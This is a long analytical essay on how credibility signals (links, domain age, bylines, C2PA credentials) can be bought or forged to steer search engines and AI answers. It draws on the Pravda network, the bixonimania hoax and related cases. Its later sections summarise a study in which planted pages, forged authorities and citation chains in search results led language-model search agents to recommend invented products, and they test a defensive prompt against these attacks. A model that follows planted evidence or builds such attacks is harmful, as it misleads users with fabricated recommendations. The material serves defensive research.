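ISD says that search engines treat even a link from a rebuttal as a sign of trust. That is true if they simply count links, but ISD didn't measure whether any of these links raised Pravda's position in search results. It also doesn't report how many had a nofollow label, which a writer can add to any link.

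A search engine could instead have a language model read the text around each link. Common Crawl's (2026) link graph from its May, June and July crawls has 2.8 billion links between 118.0 million domains. Reading 200 tokens of context for each link would cost about $56,000 at an assumed price of $0.10 per million tokens. But small models often confuse rebuttals with endorsements, so a reliable check would need a more expensive model.

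### How Common Crawl chooses what to fetch

Links affect which pages are used to train language models, as well as search. In a January post, Common Crawl (2026) explained that its crawler fetches sites more often if they have a high harmonic centrality, a measure of how closely links connect a site to the rest of the web. The post also cites a Mozilla Foundation finding that 64% of 47 language models had used a filtered version of Common Crawl's archive.

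Common Crawl calculates a domain's harmonic centrality from the smallest number of links separating it from each other domain. A domain one link away adds 1 to the score, a domain two links away adds 1/2, and so on. Common Crawl considers this measure harder to manipulate than PageRank.

Harmonic centrality is harder to manipulate with a link farm. Suppose 30 million other domains are each three links away from a central site. Each adds a third of a point, so the site scores 10 million. A forger who pointed 1,000 new domains at a target would add only 1,000 to the target's score.

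A single link from the central site would help the forger far more. The target would then be four links away from those 30 million domains, which would give it 7.5 million points, three-quarters of the central site's score. This assumes that distances are measured along links leading to a site, since otherwise a site could raise its score by linking to others. Harmonic centrality doesn't divide a page's influence among its links as PageRank does, so the link would help just as much even if the central site linked to thousands of others.

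Links to Pravda from The Atlantic and other large sites may therefore have helped it get into the archive, but nobody has separated the links' effect from that of the network's huge output and long sitemaps.

A high score isn't even reliable evidence that people recommend a site. Common Crawl's graph includes links to images, fonts and pieces of JavaScript, so a company that supplies fonts to millions of websites will score well without anyone endorsing what it publishes. Metehan Yesilyurt, a search consultant who built a tool for looking up these scores, advises people to use them only for comparing sites and not as a measure of AI ranking, according to BuzzStream's *What Does Common Crawl Mean for AI Citations?*

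### Does AI search favor well-linked sites?

Links influence search rankings, so they should also have some effect on AI systems that depend on ordinary search results. The Common Crawl post reports preliminary results from Brie Moreau, a marketer who analyzed more than two million citations in AI answers. A page in first place on Google had a 46–48% chance of being cited. The chance fell to about 37% for second place and 19–20% for tenth.

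These figures show that AI systems tend to cite pages that Google ranks highly, but they don't isolate the effect of links. Google combines links with many other signals, and a page with a clear answer may both rank highly and be cited for that reason alone. The experiment by Guerra and colleagues doesn't isolate the effect either, because its old, well-linked domain differed from the new sites in age and indexing as well as links. A proper test would add links to a random half of otherwise similar pages and compare how often AI systems cite each half.

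Editorial.Link (2025), a link-building agency, surveyed people who sell search optimization. Of the respondents, 73.2% believed that backlinks affect a site's chance of appearing in AI search results, but only a minority thought that a site needs backlinks to rank high on Google. These opinions explain why people continue to buy links, but they are poor evidence of what links do.

### What links and used domains cost

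The price of a link depends heavily on the site that provides it. BuzzStream's *The Cost of Guest Posts, Based on 500k Sites* (2026) reports prices for a new article containing the buyer's link, based on 257,267 sites with complete data. BuzzStream's *The Cost of Link Insertions, Based on ~420k Sites* (2026) covers links added to existing articles. BuzzStream calls a site "top tier" if it has at least 100,000 visits a month from search and a score of at least 81 out of 100 for its own backlinks.

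| Purchase | Average price |
|---|---|
| Link in an existing article, sites with the weakest backlinks | $113 |
| Link in an existing article, all sites | $179 |
| New article, from the cheapest vendor for each site | $295 |
| New article, from a typical vendor | $461 |
| New article on a high-quality site | $3,130 |
| New article on a top-tier site | $6,018 |

Most of the placements for sale are nearly worthless. BuzzStream rated 96.2% of the sites as low quality, and 39.6% had no visitors from search. Only 1.37%, or about 3,500 sites, were high quality or top tier. The most expensive placement, on a news site, was listed at more than $125,000. BuzzStream favors publicity campaigns over bought articles, so it has some reason to stress how bad the market is. Its *Link Building Pricing and Costs* (2026) estimates that links earned through such campaigns cost $1,250 to $1,500 each.

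Buyers seem to expect better links than they can afford. Respondents to Editorial.Link's survey considered about $509 an acceptable price for one high-quality backlink, a sixth of the price BuzzStream found for an article on a high-quality site.

A forger can also buy a domain that already has links. GoDaddy adds more than 50,000 expired domains to its auctions every day and now shows buyers how many sites link to each one (Mozyrko, *What's new in GoDaddy Auctions*). Used domains are cheap. Dynadot's *Q2 2026 Domain Intelligence Report* (2026) gives a median price of $18.87 for more than 54,000 sales on the company's marketplace, 89% of them under $50.

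Old links hardly raised those prices, as the median for domains with 10,000 backlinks was 5% higher than for domains with 50. If thousands of links were strong evidence of quality, buyers would presumably bid more for domains that had them. Buyers may know that many of the links came from spammers, or that Google could stop counting them once the domain is sold.

Some attackers exploit another site's reputation instead of paying to build their own. *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks* (2024) examines subdomains that attackers hijacked through abandoned cloud services. Of the parent domains, 98.5% were more than a year old, and most were more than ten years old. The attackers also favored domains with backlinks, especially from reputable sites. Those links are real, but the people who made them were recommending the legitimate owner's site, not the attackers' content.

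Google prohibits most of these practices. Its spam policies forbid buying links to improve a ranking, unless the links are labeled sponsored or nofollow, and forbid reusing an expired domain mainly to manipulate search results. They also cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in Google Search. A site that breaks these policies can rank lower or disappear from the results. Yet Google generally presumes that a new page is as good as the rest of its domain, so a respected domain is worth buying or stealing. In Editorial.Link's survey, 56% of respondents doubted that Google could reliably identify and discount paid links.

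### Many links or a few trusted ones

A farm of 1,000 new domains would cost $10,000 for a year, while one article on a top-tier site would cost just over $6,000. Under ordinary PageRank, the farm might be the better purchase. If the score starts from trusted sites, the farm's links add nothing by themselves, but a link from the article could add a great deal.

An AI company can make trusted links harder to buy by choosing its seeds carefully. It can check online marketplaces for sites that sell links and leave those sites off its list. Links from government sites are almost impossible to buy through these marketplaces. BuzzStream found only one site with a .gov address, a Nigerian high court's, in the 421,259-site database behind its price studies. A forger would then have to buy links from sites that get their trust second-hand from the seeds. It would take about 120 of these to match one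 link from a seed, which at $461 each would cost about $55,000.

The $6,018 price of a top-tier article would deter a wristband maker that pays $520 a quarter for GEO, since it equals almost three years of that service. It wouldn't deter a government, as Israel's $6 million contract with Clock Tower X would cover nearly a thousand such articles. A publisher that fills gaps in the news may get links from large sites for free. Pravda received links from 34 large sites that treated it as reliable, and at $6,018 each they would have cost about $205,000.

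## Does provenance show that a page is credible?

Provenance shows where a page came from, not whether it is accurate. Thomas Germain, a BBC journalist, published an article ranking hot-dog-eating technology journalists on his own website under his own name. Anyone could have confirmed those details, but he had made up the ranking. Provenance can still help, because someone who knows who published a false article can check that publisher's other work or demand a correction.

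### What each kind of evidence supports

People use provenance to support at least five claims, each of which needs its own evidence: who controls a domain, who wrote the text, when it appeared, whether anyone has changed it since, and whether the publisher is reliable.

| Evidence | What it can show | How a forger can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Byline or "about" page | Who wrote the text, if an outside source confirms it | Invent a person |
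| Domain registration | When someone first registered the domain, and sometimes who owns it | Hide the owner's name, or buy an old domain |
| Encryption certificate | That a visitor has reached this domain and nobody altered the page on the way | Get a certificate for a lookalike domain |
| Web archive | That this text was at this address by a certain date | Ask archives not to collect the site |
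| Signed content credential | Which key signed the text, and whether anyone altered it afterward | Sign a false text, or remove the credential |
| Publisher rating | How reliable the publisher has been | Start again under a new name |

A byline and a printed date are only the publisher's own statements. Domain records come from an outside company, but since European privacy law tightened in 2018 they usually omit the owner's name. To find out who runs a site, investigators may then need other traces, like those that connected the Pravda sites to TigerWeb.

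Browsers have long displayed a padlock beside the web address of a site with an encryption certificate. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit organization, issues these certificates automatically and for free to anyone who can show that they control a domain. A fake newspaper can therefore get a valid certificate for its own address.

Web archives are better evidence of timing. If the Internet Archive saved a page on 3 February, the text was online by then, though it may have appeared earlier. Two saved copies with different wording show that somebody changed the page in between.

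Only ratings directly address reliability. The browser tool that Milner and colleagues built for fact-checkers shows a warning if a list names a site as unreliable, and a weaker notice if a fact-checker has mentioned the site while debunking something. On social media it looks up the individual account, because a rating for X as a whole would be useless for judging the BBC's account there. An unlisted site gets no warning, which a hurried user could mistake for evidence that the site is reliable.

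Most sites will never get a rating. Common Crawl's link graph contains 118 million domains. If 1,000 people each rated one domain a day, they would need about 323 years to rate them all. A rating also describes a publisher's usual work, but even a careful publisher can publish a false article.

### Signing one article

A digital signature is much harder to forge than a byline. The main standard for signing media comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Suppose Germain had used it to sign his hot-dog article.

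His software would first calculate the article's hash, a fixed-length number that serves as the file's fingerprint. Changing one hot dog to two would produce a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to write another article with the same hash. The software would then record the hash along with other statements about the article, such as which program produced it. C2PA's specification calls each statement an assertion and the record that lists them a claim.

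The software would sign the claim with a private key, a secret number that only its owner should have. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. In RSA, one of the methods available, signing means raising the claim's own hash to the power of the private key and keeping the remainder after dividing by a number *n*. Checking does the same to the signature with the public key. If *n* is 33, the private key is 7, the public key is 3 and the claim's hash is 4, then:

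4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16

16³ = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4

The signature is 16, and checking it gives back the original 4. Someone who altered the article would also have to alter the hash recorded in the claim. The claim's own hash would then change, perhaps to 9, but the signature would still give 4, so the check would fail. With numbers this small, anyone could work out the private key by splitting 33 into 3 × 11. Real systems use an *n* with hundreds of digits, which today's computers can't split in any useful time.

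So far the check shows only that somebody with a particular key signed the claim. A certificate connects that key to a name. The issuer signs the certificate, and a second issuer may vouch for the first, and so on up to an issuer on the checking software's trusted list. The software verifies each signature in this chain.

Germain's article would pass every one of these checks, even though the championship it cited doesn't exist. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) argues that a signed image's credentials can also be valid and misleading at once. C2PA's own principles rule out judging provenance as "good" or "bad" and limit the check to whether the statements are intact, correctly formed and attached to the right file.

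A signature may not identify the writer. Since January 2024, C2PA's default trust list has covered issuers that certify hardware and software, so the named signer may be a camera or a publishing program. A plagiarist could also remove Germain's credential and sign the copy with another key. According to C2PA's security guidance, the system offers no protection against complete removal of a credential.

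### Credentials for text and web pages

C2PA began with media such as photographs and video, and added plain text in version 2.3, dated December 2025. Version 2.4 followed in April 2026. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, from a company that sells signing services, describes three ways to attach a credential under the new version:

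- Invisible characters at the end of plain text, which remain when somebody copies and pastes it.
- A block inside a comment, for files such as source code or Markdown.
- An element in the head of an HTML page, which either contains the credential or links to it.

Web pages are awkward to sign because the hash covers the exact bytes of the file. According to writerslogic's *c2pa-html*, a software library for signing pages, a publishing system or delivery network can stop a page from matching its hash even by removing spaces or changing the style of quotation marks. A publisher therefore has to sign a page after all such processing.

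AI systems make provenance even harder to verify. A retrieval system usually strips out menus and styling before it gives the text to a model, so it would have to check the credential before stripping the page. If a network such as Cloudflare's converts the page to Markdown for a crawler, the original hash can't match that copy. A filter that removes invisible characters to guard against hidden instructions would also remove any credential encoded in them.

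Most adoption so far involves pictures. Canon (2026) announced a system that lets news organizations manage signed photographs from two of its cameras, starting in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in May. In April the International Press Telecommunications Council said its WordPress tool had met C2PA's conformance requirements. According to Numbers Protocol's *Weekly Summary Letter* (2026), the tool can sign every image and video, along with its caption and date, as a site publishes it. The letter doesn't mention the text of articles.

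The Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the technology, had more than 6,000 members in January 2026, according to AgentWiki. Members don't necessarily sign what they publish, and no one seems to have counted how many articles carry a valid credential. C2PA added support for plain text only recently, so the number is probably tiny, and an AI search system that required signed text would have almost nothing to cite.

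### When a genuine key signs a fake

In 2025 a photographer known as Horshack showed that Nikon's Z6 III camera could put a genuine signature on an AI-generated image. Nikon suspended its image authenticity service and promised to revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*.

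PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that, despite the suspension, users who already had certificates could still sign new images as long as they didn't synchronize their cameras with Nikon's online service. Online checking tools also continued to accept the images.

Revocation didn't fully solve this either, as Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues found in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026). Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later one of Adobe's tools still reported the fake's signature as valid. Another company's tool reported it as invalid, and neither tool's report included the revocation.

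C2PA makes checking for revoked certificates optional to protect privacy. The only method it permits is asking an online service about a particular certificate, which can reveal what somebody is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that downloading a list of revoked certificates would be more private, but C2PA forbids this.

They also found that a forger can replace the trusted timestamp, which is supposed to show when somebody signed a file, without breaking the signature, because nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp. C2PA's specification says that the credential on a photograph "would remain valid indefinitely". But an image from a pilot project run by Arizona's secretary of state passed the check in January 2025 and failed it a year later, although nobody had changed the file.

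Some of this criticism goes beyond what C2PA promises. C2PA claims to detect tampering with the credential and with the parts of the file that the hash covers. The researchers add three goals, such as agreement between different checking tools. But a stolen key that remains usable also defeats C2PA's own goals. The published failures involve images, but signed text depends on the same certificates and timestamps. C2PA adopted some of the researchers' suggestions in version 2.3 but addressed none of their remaining concerns in version 2.4.

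### Forging an author, a newspaper or an institute

Most forgers don't need to attack a signature, because readers and AI systems rarely require one. The table uses the earlier assumptions that a domain costs $10 a year and an article costs three cents.

| Forgery | Example | Minimum cost | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented author | The "expert" reviewers of the Apollo-9 wristband | Nothing beyond the article | Looking for the person elsewhere |
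| Cloned news site | Doppelgänger's copies of European newspapers | About $10 a year | The web address |
| Invented institute | The World Center for Strategic Studies | About $10 a year | No staff or work that outsiders can confirm |
| Planted paper | The bixonimania preprints | Little or nothing | Reading the paper |

The Russian campaign Doppelgänger copied the design of newspapers such as *Le Monde* and *Der Spiegel* and put the copies at similar addresses, for example by replacing ".fr" or ".de" with another ending. American authorities seized 32 of the campaign's domains in September 2024, which would cost $320 to replace at $10 each.

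A cloned site mainly deceives people, who recognize the logo and don't look closely at the address. A crawler may discard the logo but records the address, so an AI company could catch these copies by comparing the newspaper named on a page with the domain that newspaper uses. An invented institute is harder to catch because there is no real one to compare it with. The Foundation to Battle Injustice, the fake human rights group in the Demos audit, has also built up a history of its own since 2021.

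### The disease that didn't exist

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, tested how readily an invented scholar would be accepted. She made up bixonimania, an eye condition supposedly linked to screens and blue light, to show her students, many of them in medicine, how a loose mention of a condition could become an established disease in a language model's answers. She described the experiment in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*.

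She mentioned the condition in blogs and posted preprints, academic papers that haven't been peer reviewed. Because she expected AI systems to favor universities and individual researchers, she invented a lead author at a nonexistent university in a nonexistent city. She also left obvious clues. The author's name roughly means "the lying loser", the methods section states that the whole paper is made up, and the acknowledgments thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

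Osmanovic Thunström then described symptoms to chatbots without naming the disease. They first suggested common causes such as conjunctivitis and allergies. After she ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen, they eventually suggested bixonimania. This is a harder test than asking about an invented term by name, although her answers led the chatbots toward it.

The experiment shows that false medical papers can reach a chatbot's answers, but not that the invented university helped. The researcher didn't test a version of the paper without the university, and she found that chatbots had picked up the blog posts too. She had planned the test around chatbots being trained on Common Crawl data, but she says she noticed the effect "immediately", so some of the chatbots may have found the pages through a search.

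Her invented paper later gained some real provenance when other researchers cited it in a peer-reviewed journal and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. She believes this made language models treat it as more credible. The journal and its authors existed, so checking their identities would have found nothing wrong, but opening the cited paper would have exposed the mistake in a minute.

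### Do AI systems use provenance?

Developers do use provenance in a crude way when they exclude whole domains, as TildeOpen's developers did with the Pravda sites. They need only the domain name to do this, not a signature.

There is less evidence that a page's source affects how models use the page after retrieval. In the Demos audit, nearly a third of answers didn't mention that the foundation was under sanctions, although this was public information. Guerra and colleagues found that a clear author, organization and date didn't raise a page's chances of retrieval or citation.

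A direct test would give a model the same text under different publishers' names and compare its answers. Neither the bixonimania experiment nor Guerra and colleagues' comparison of old and new domains did this.

Some researchers have tried to judge credibility without looking at the source at all. Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CrEst*, score each retrieved document by how closely its meaning agrees with the others. They represent each document as a point in space and assume that the truth is another, unseen point. If δ is the squared distance between two documents, then document *i*'s squared distance from the truth is:

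½(δ*ᵢⱼ* + δ*ᵢₖ* − δ*ⱼₖ*)

The method scores a document's credibility as 1 divided by that distance. It raised one small model's accuracy on a set of questions from 43% to 50%, so agreement can be useful when most of the documents are sound.

But suppose a search finds two copies of a false story and one accurate report. The squared distance is 1 between the copies and 9 between each copy and the accurate report. Each copy is then ½(1 + 9 − 9) = 0.5 from the supposed truth and gets a credibility score of 2. The accurate report is ½(9 + 9 − 1) = 8.5 away and scores about 0.12.

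Adila and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when more than half of the documents are unreliable, but they consider such cases rare. These cases are much more common in a data void, where provenance would help. For example, an AI system that knew who ran the twenty Pravda sites with the story of Zelenskyy's call could count them as one source.

### New, anonymous and poor publishers

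A rule that favors established sources would put honest newcomers at a serious disadvantage. Suppose that 1,000 accurate sites and 100 deceptive ones open this year, and an AI company ignores any domain less than two years old. The company would exclude ten accurate sites for every deceptive one. A forger could avoid the rule by buying an old domain for about $20, while an honest newcomer with a new domain would have to wait two years.

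According to imgkey, an anonymous website about C2PA, checking software labels a signer "untrusted" if the signer's certificate doesn't lead back to the trust list, even if the signature is sound. The site says the usual approach is to put such signers in a separate category rather than reject them. That is sensible, but a reader who sees "untrusted" may think it means the signer was rejected.

Anonymous writers have good reason to avoid certificates that name them. A reporter in a dictatorship could go to prison for signing an article. C2PA's first specification allowed a signer to use a pseudonym or remain anonymous. The current trust list may also protect the reporter, since a certified program can sign without naming its user. But everyone who uses that program shares its signature, so the reporter can't build a reputation through it.

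A writer could instead sign every article with the same self-made key. Readers would never learn the writer's name, but they could tell that the person who reported accurately last year also signed today's article. An AI company that wants to be fair to anonymous publishers should track these keys rather than treat every unlisted signer as a stranger.

Lists of approved publishers can also protect the companies already on them. A listed newspaper gets more citations, which may bring it readers, fees and further recognition, while an unlisted rival has fewer chances to show its quality. Being listed also doesn't guarantee that a publisher is careful. The Atlantic, Politico and Forbes would probably be on most such lists, and all three linked to Pravda as a reliable source.

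### A record that others can check

Bylines, "about" pages and publication dates are easy to fake because the publisher supplies them. Records kept by others are more reliable because the publisher can't easily change them. For example, a forger who buys an old domain can't rewrite the copies of it in web archives, which may show that a site now covering the war in Ukraine was a bakery's home page until recently.

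A site's age alone doesn't show that it is credible, however. A forger could register a domain today and publish one generated article a week for five years. The 260 articles would cost $7.80 and the domain $50, so by 2031 the site would have an unbroken, fully archived history for less than $60.

That forger would lack a history of claims that other people had been able to test. A local newspaper that reports council votes, court verdicts and football scores makes hundreds of claims a year that its readers can check. An AI company could sample those old reports, compare them with official results and see whether the paper corrected its errors. A check of this kind would count against RT, which has published under its own name for about two decades.

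## What happens when several signals are faked at once, and what can AI companies do?

An AI company that can't rely on readers, links or provenance alone might try combining them. Suppose a page is as likely to be honest as deceptive, so the odds are 1 to 1. Suppose also that regular readers, links from other sites, and a named publisher with an archived history are each five times as common on honest pages as on deceptive ones. If these signals are independent, the company can multiply the odds by five for each one it finds. A page with all three then has odds of 125 to 1, or about a 99% chance of being honest.

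That multiplication is wrong if one purchase supplies all three signals. A $6,018 article on a top-tier news site comes with the site's readers, its backlinks and its publisher's name. Once the company has found one of these signals, the other two add no evidence, so it should multiply by five only once. The odds that the page is not deceptive are then 5 to 1, a probability of 83%. The company would expect one such page in 126 to be deceptive, when one in six is.

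Even the 83% figure assumes that few forgers buy the package. If half of honest pages and a tenth of deceptive ones have it, it is five times as common on honest pages. But if AI companies start rewarding the package, more forgers will buy it. Once 40% of deceptive pages have it, the odds that a page with the package is honest fall to 1.25 to 1, or 56%.

### Three invented pages

AI systems seem to make the same mistake when they read search results. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) used a test they called SearchGEO to ask 13 language models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. The models searched a stored copy of real Google results, in which the researchers had replaced one or three of the ten results with pages promoting an invented product, such as "GlucoBalance Pro" for a question about type 2 diabetes supplements.

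Each model answered every question once with clean results and once under each of six attacks, making 308 cases per model. An attack succeeded if the answer recommended the invented product, even with a general caution such as "consult a professional". None of the 572 answers based on clean results recommended it.

| Attack | What the model found | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | An ordinary page with an invisible command to recommend the product | 0.3% |
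| Hidden claim | An ordinary page with invisible praise for the product | 2.4% |
| Misleading snippet | A search extract that praised the product, for a page that didn't mention it | 1.2% |
| Forged authority | One page by an apparent expert or institution | 14.2% |
| Synthetic consensus | Three different kinds of page that agreed and didn't mention one another | 24.8% |
| Authority with a citation chain | A forged study, a review that cited it and a forum thread that cited both | 37.2% |

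The most successful attack imitated all three credibility signals. Its study appeared to come from an institution, its citations resembled links, and its forum thread suggested that people were interested. The models received only each result's address, title, snippet and text, so the attacker needed no real links or readers. At the prices assumed earlier, three such pages on three new domains would cost about $30 a year.

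The researchers used Gemini 3 Flash to find out why three pages worked better than one. Repeating the same authoritative page two or three times made almost no difference. But in the consensus attack, the success rate rose from 39% with one page to 55% with two and 77% with three. The pages' position among the ten results had no significant effect. The model apparently responded to how many different people seemed to have written the pages, without accounting for the possibility that one person wrote them all.

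Chen and colleagues suggest that safety training has taught models to recognize hostile instructions but not planted evidence. The hidden-text attacks on Gemini 3 Flash support this. Commands succeeded in 2.3% of cases and claims in 18.2%, although both were hidden in the same parts of the page.

The choice of model made an even bigger difference. The table shows eight of the 13, with the average for all of them.

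| Model | Forged authority | Synthetic consensus | Citation chain | All six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6.8% | 9.1% | 22.7% | 6.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% | 9.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 22.7% | 34.1% | 61.4% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% | 21.2% |
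| Gemini 3 Flash | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% | 31.4% |
| Average of 13 models | 14.2% | 24.8% | 37.2% | 13.4% |

The most resistant models avoided recommending the invented product in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often said that the planted pages might be coordinated and based its answer on other pages. GPT-5.4 mini searched little and seems to have relied on what it had learned in training. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged almost five searches per question, more than any other model, but still recommended the product in 9.1% of attacks.

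Smaller, cheaper models usually did worse than larger ones from the same company. The researchers warn that "pricing tiers effectively become safety tiers" if customers on a cheap plan aren't told that their model is easier to fool.

The citation chain's success rate also varied by subject. It succeeded on 65.7% of questions about consumer technology, 42.0% of those about law, 23.1% about health and 18.2% about finance. Developers may have trained their models to be more careful about health and finance.

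Some attacks changed an answer without getting a recommendation. For example, an answer could treat the invented product as a reasonable option but not recommend it. The researchers scored how far each answer moved toward the attacker's claim, from 0 to 1. Of the citation-chain attacks that counted as failures, 15% moved the answer by at least 0.3.

These figures cover only cases where the attacker's pages have already reached the search results, and getting them there is often the hardest part. The success rate on the live web would be lower for any subject with real competition for search rankings. GPT-5.4 mini judged the answers, including its own. Its verdicts matched a Claude model's on a sample, but nobody has rechecked the full set.

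### Finding sources that copied each other

Twenty agreeing pages are strong evidence if twenty people checked the claim, but not if nineteen copied it. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), a database paper by Xin Luna Dong, Laure Berti-Équille and Divesh Srivastava, addresses this problem. It starts from the idea that shared mistakes reveal copying much better than shared facts do. Two independent reference books will both give Paris as the capital of France because it is the only right answer, but they are very unlikely to give the same wrong city.

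Let *e* be the share of facts that a source gets wrong on its own, *n* the number of equally likely wrong answers to each question, and *c* the share of its facts that a copier takes from the other source. The table uses invented values of 0.1 for *e*, 50 for *n* and 0.8 for *c*.

| What two sources give | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same right answer | (1 − *e*)² = 0.81 | *c*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *c*)(1 − *e*)² = 0.882 | 1.09 |
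| The same wrong answer | *e*²/*n* = 0.0002 | *ce* + (1 − *c*)*e*²/*n* = 0.08 | 400 |
| Different answers | 0.1898 | (1 − *c*) × 0.1898 = 0.038 | 0.2 |

One shared mistake multiplies the odds of copying by 400, while ten shared correct answers together multiply them by only 2.3. The misspelling "BRIKS" on many Pravda sites is therefore strong evidence of a common origin.

An AI system can then give copied pages less weight. If it is certain that twenty sites copied at a rate of 80%, it can count the first as one source, the next as 0.2, the one after that as 0.04, and so on. All twenty then add up to about 1.25 sources, so the twenty Pravda sites that carried the story of Zelenskyy's phone call would together have only slightly more weight than one site.

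The difficulty is that the system has to identify which answers are wrong. The 2009 method starts with a guess, uses it to look for copying, reduces the weight of the copies and revises the guess, repeating until the results settle. That can work when enough independent sources cover a subject. In a data void, the only three pages about an invented supplement would agree with one another, so the method would begin by treating their claims as true, and agreement on true claims is hardly any evidence of copying. The method from Adila and colleagues has a similar problem because it gives pages credit for agreeing.

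A forger can also ask a language model for three separately worded articles, which would leave few shared errors. The investigator would need other clues, such as a common server or a product that nobody had mentioned until recently. A genuine new product might look similar, because the first articles about it often come from one press release.

### Filtering before training

A developer has the most time to look for these clues before training, when no user is waiting for an answer. It also has good reason to look then, because harmful material is hard to remove from a trained model.

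The safest filters exclude known sites. Tests that judge pages by their style wrongly flag too many honest ones, and removing duplicates misses reworded copies. But developers can only exclude a site once it has been identified, which may happen after a model is trained. They might also want to keep some propaganda and label it, since a model that wasn't trained on a false story may be slower to recognize it.

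According to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), China's internet regulator said the companies behind four major chatbots, including Doubao and Qwen, had tightened their review of training material and answers. The state news agency gives no figures for how much training material the companies removed or for any improvement in the chatbots' answers.

### Demoting pages in the search index

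Filtering training data doesn't stop a chatbot from using pages it finds through a search. A search company can rank those pages lower or remove them from its index.

Google extended its spam policy to AI answers in May 2026. Schwartz compares the old and new wording in *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*. The old definition of spam covered techniques used to deceive people or "manipulate our Search systems into ranking content highly". The new one refers to featuring content prominently and adds "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search".

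The change is narrower than it may appear. The rule against "scaled content abuse" describes much of what Pravda does, including scraping and translating other sites' articles, but it still applies to pages made mainly to manipulate "search rankings". Arguing that it cares only about AI answers probably wouldn't help a publisher much, because Google reserves the right to act against any kind of spam. The rule also covers only pages that offer little or no value to users, which should protect documentation such as Stripe's.

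Google has a separate rule for articles that outsiders place on a respected site mainly to benefit from its ranking. Outside the European Economic Area, it can penalize the pages by hand. Inside the area, it may instead treat them as separate from the main site, so that they rank on their own merits. The European approach removes the signals that came with the purchase, so it deals directly with the problem in the opening calculation, even though it looks like a weaker punishment.

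The policy says that Google uses automated systems and human reviewers, but not how many sites they have demoted for manipulating AI answers. Thomas Germain's hot-dog ranking fooled Google's AI products before Google changed the policy's wording, so it can't show whether enforcement has improved since. Repeating his experiment with several hundred invented pages would be a better test.

A search engine can help without catching every page. Suppose a forger publishes three pages for a consensus attack on Gemini 3 Flash, and each has an independent 50% chance of reaching the search results. Given the success rates for one, two and three pages, the attack would work about 45% of the time. If the search engine demoted the pages enough to cut each one's chance to 10%, the attack would work about 11% of the time.

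The Chinese AI company DeepSeek has similarly promised that its own search service, which it opened to developers on 17 October, will filter out search cheating, GEO manipulation and poor AI-generated text. 寻空 (2026), in *留给GEO的时间不多了 AI推荐需更可信*, points out that announcing a filter doesn't mean the company can recognize every kind of manipulation.

### Excluding known sites from searches

An AI company that doesn't run its own index can still refuse to use certain sites. GDI proposes, as a partial solution, that companies keep an up-to-date exclusion list of sites attributed to hostile states. In its small test, a list of 191 sites didn't clearly make Claude less likely to agree with false claims.

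Companies don't appear to have applied even the most obvious version of such a list. The EU blocked RT and Sputnik in 2022. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (September 2026) reported that Reporters Without Borders had found that most chatbots still gave users access to sanctioned Russian outlets.

Russian speakers would probably benefit most from a list. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for NATO's communications research center in Riga, examined 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of Russian-language answers, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. An answer may cite a source to rebut it, so these aren't rates of false answers.

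The rate didn't rise as the election approached, which the researchers take as a sign that the differences came mainly from how the assistants retrieve pages. If so, AI companies could reduce them without waiting for Russia to publish less, for example by giving more weight to independent Russian-language news. An exclusion list alone would leave gaps on subjects that only the excluded sites had covered.

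Checking whether a list works is hard. GDI found that Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations. An auditor who looked only at the citations could therefore miss an excluded site that still influenced the answer.

Lists also need constant maintenance. A propagandist could replace 191 domains for $1,910 a year, at $10 each, although the new sites would lack the age and links of the old ones. Somebody has to decide who belongs on the list, and a company that lets a government decide may end up excluding that government's domestic critics along with foreign propaganda.

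### Telling the model to be suspicious

A company can also tell the model to be careful with sites that get past the list. Chen and colleagues wrote a defensive prompt based on guidance from OWASP, an organization that publishes advice on software security. The prompt included instructions to rank sources by quality, look for two or three independent sources before accepting a claim, and treat all web pages as possibly hostile. The researchers also tested the models in OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, with nearly all of its default settings.

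| Model | No defense | Defensive prompt | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 13.6% |

The prompt lowered the overall attack success rate on all three models, but it didn't stop the citation chain attack. That attack's success rate fell from 61.4% to 45.5% on DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 45.5% to 25.0% on MiniMax M2.7. On Gemini 3 Flash it rose from 65.9% to 68.2%, a difference of one case in 44. Asking for two or three independent sources may not help when an attacker has supplied three that look independent.

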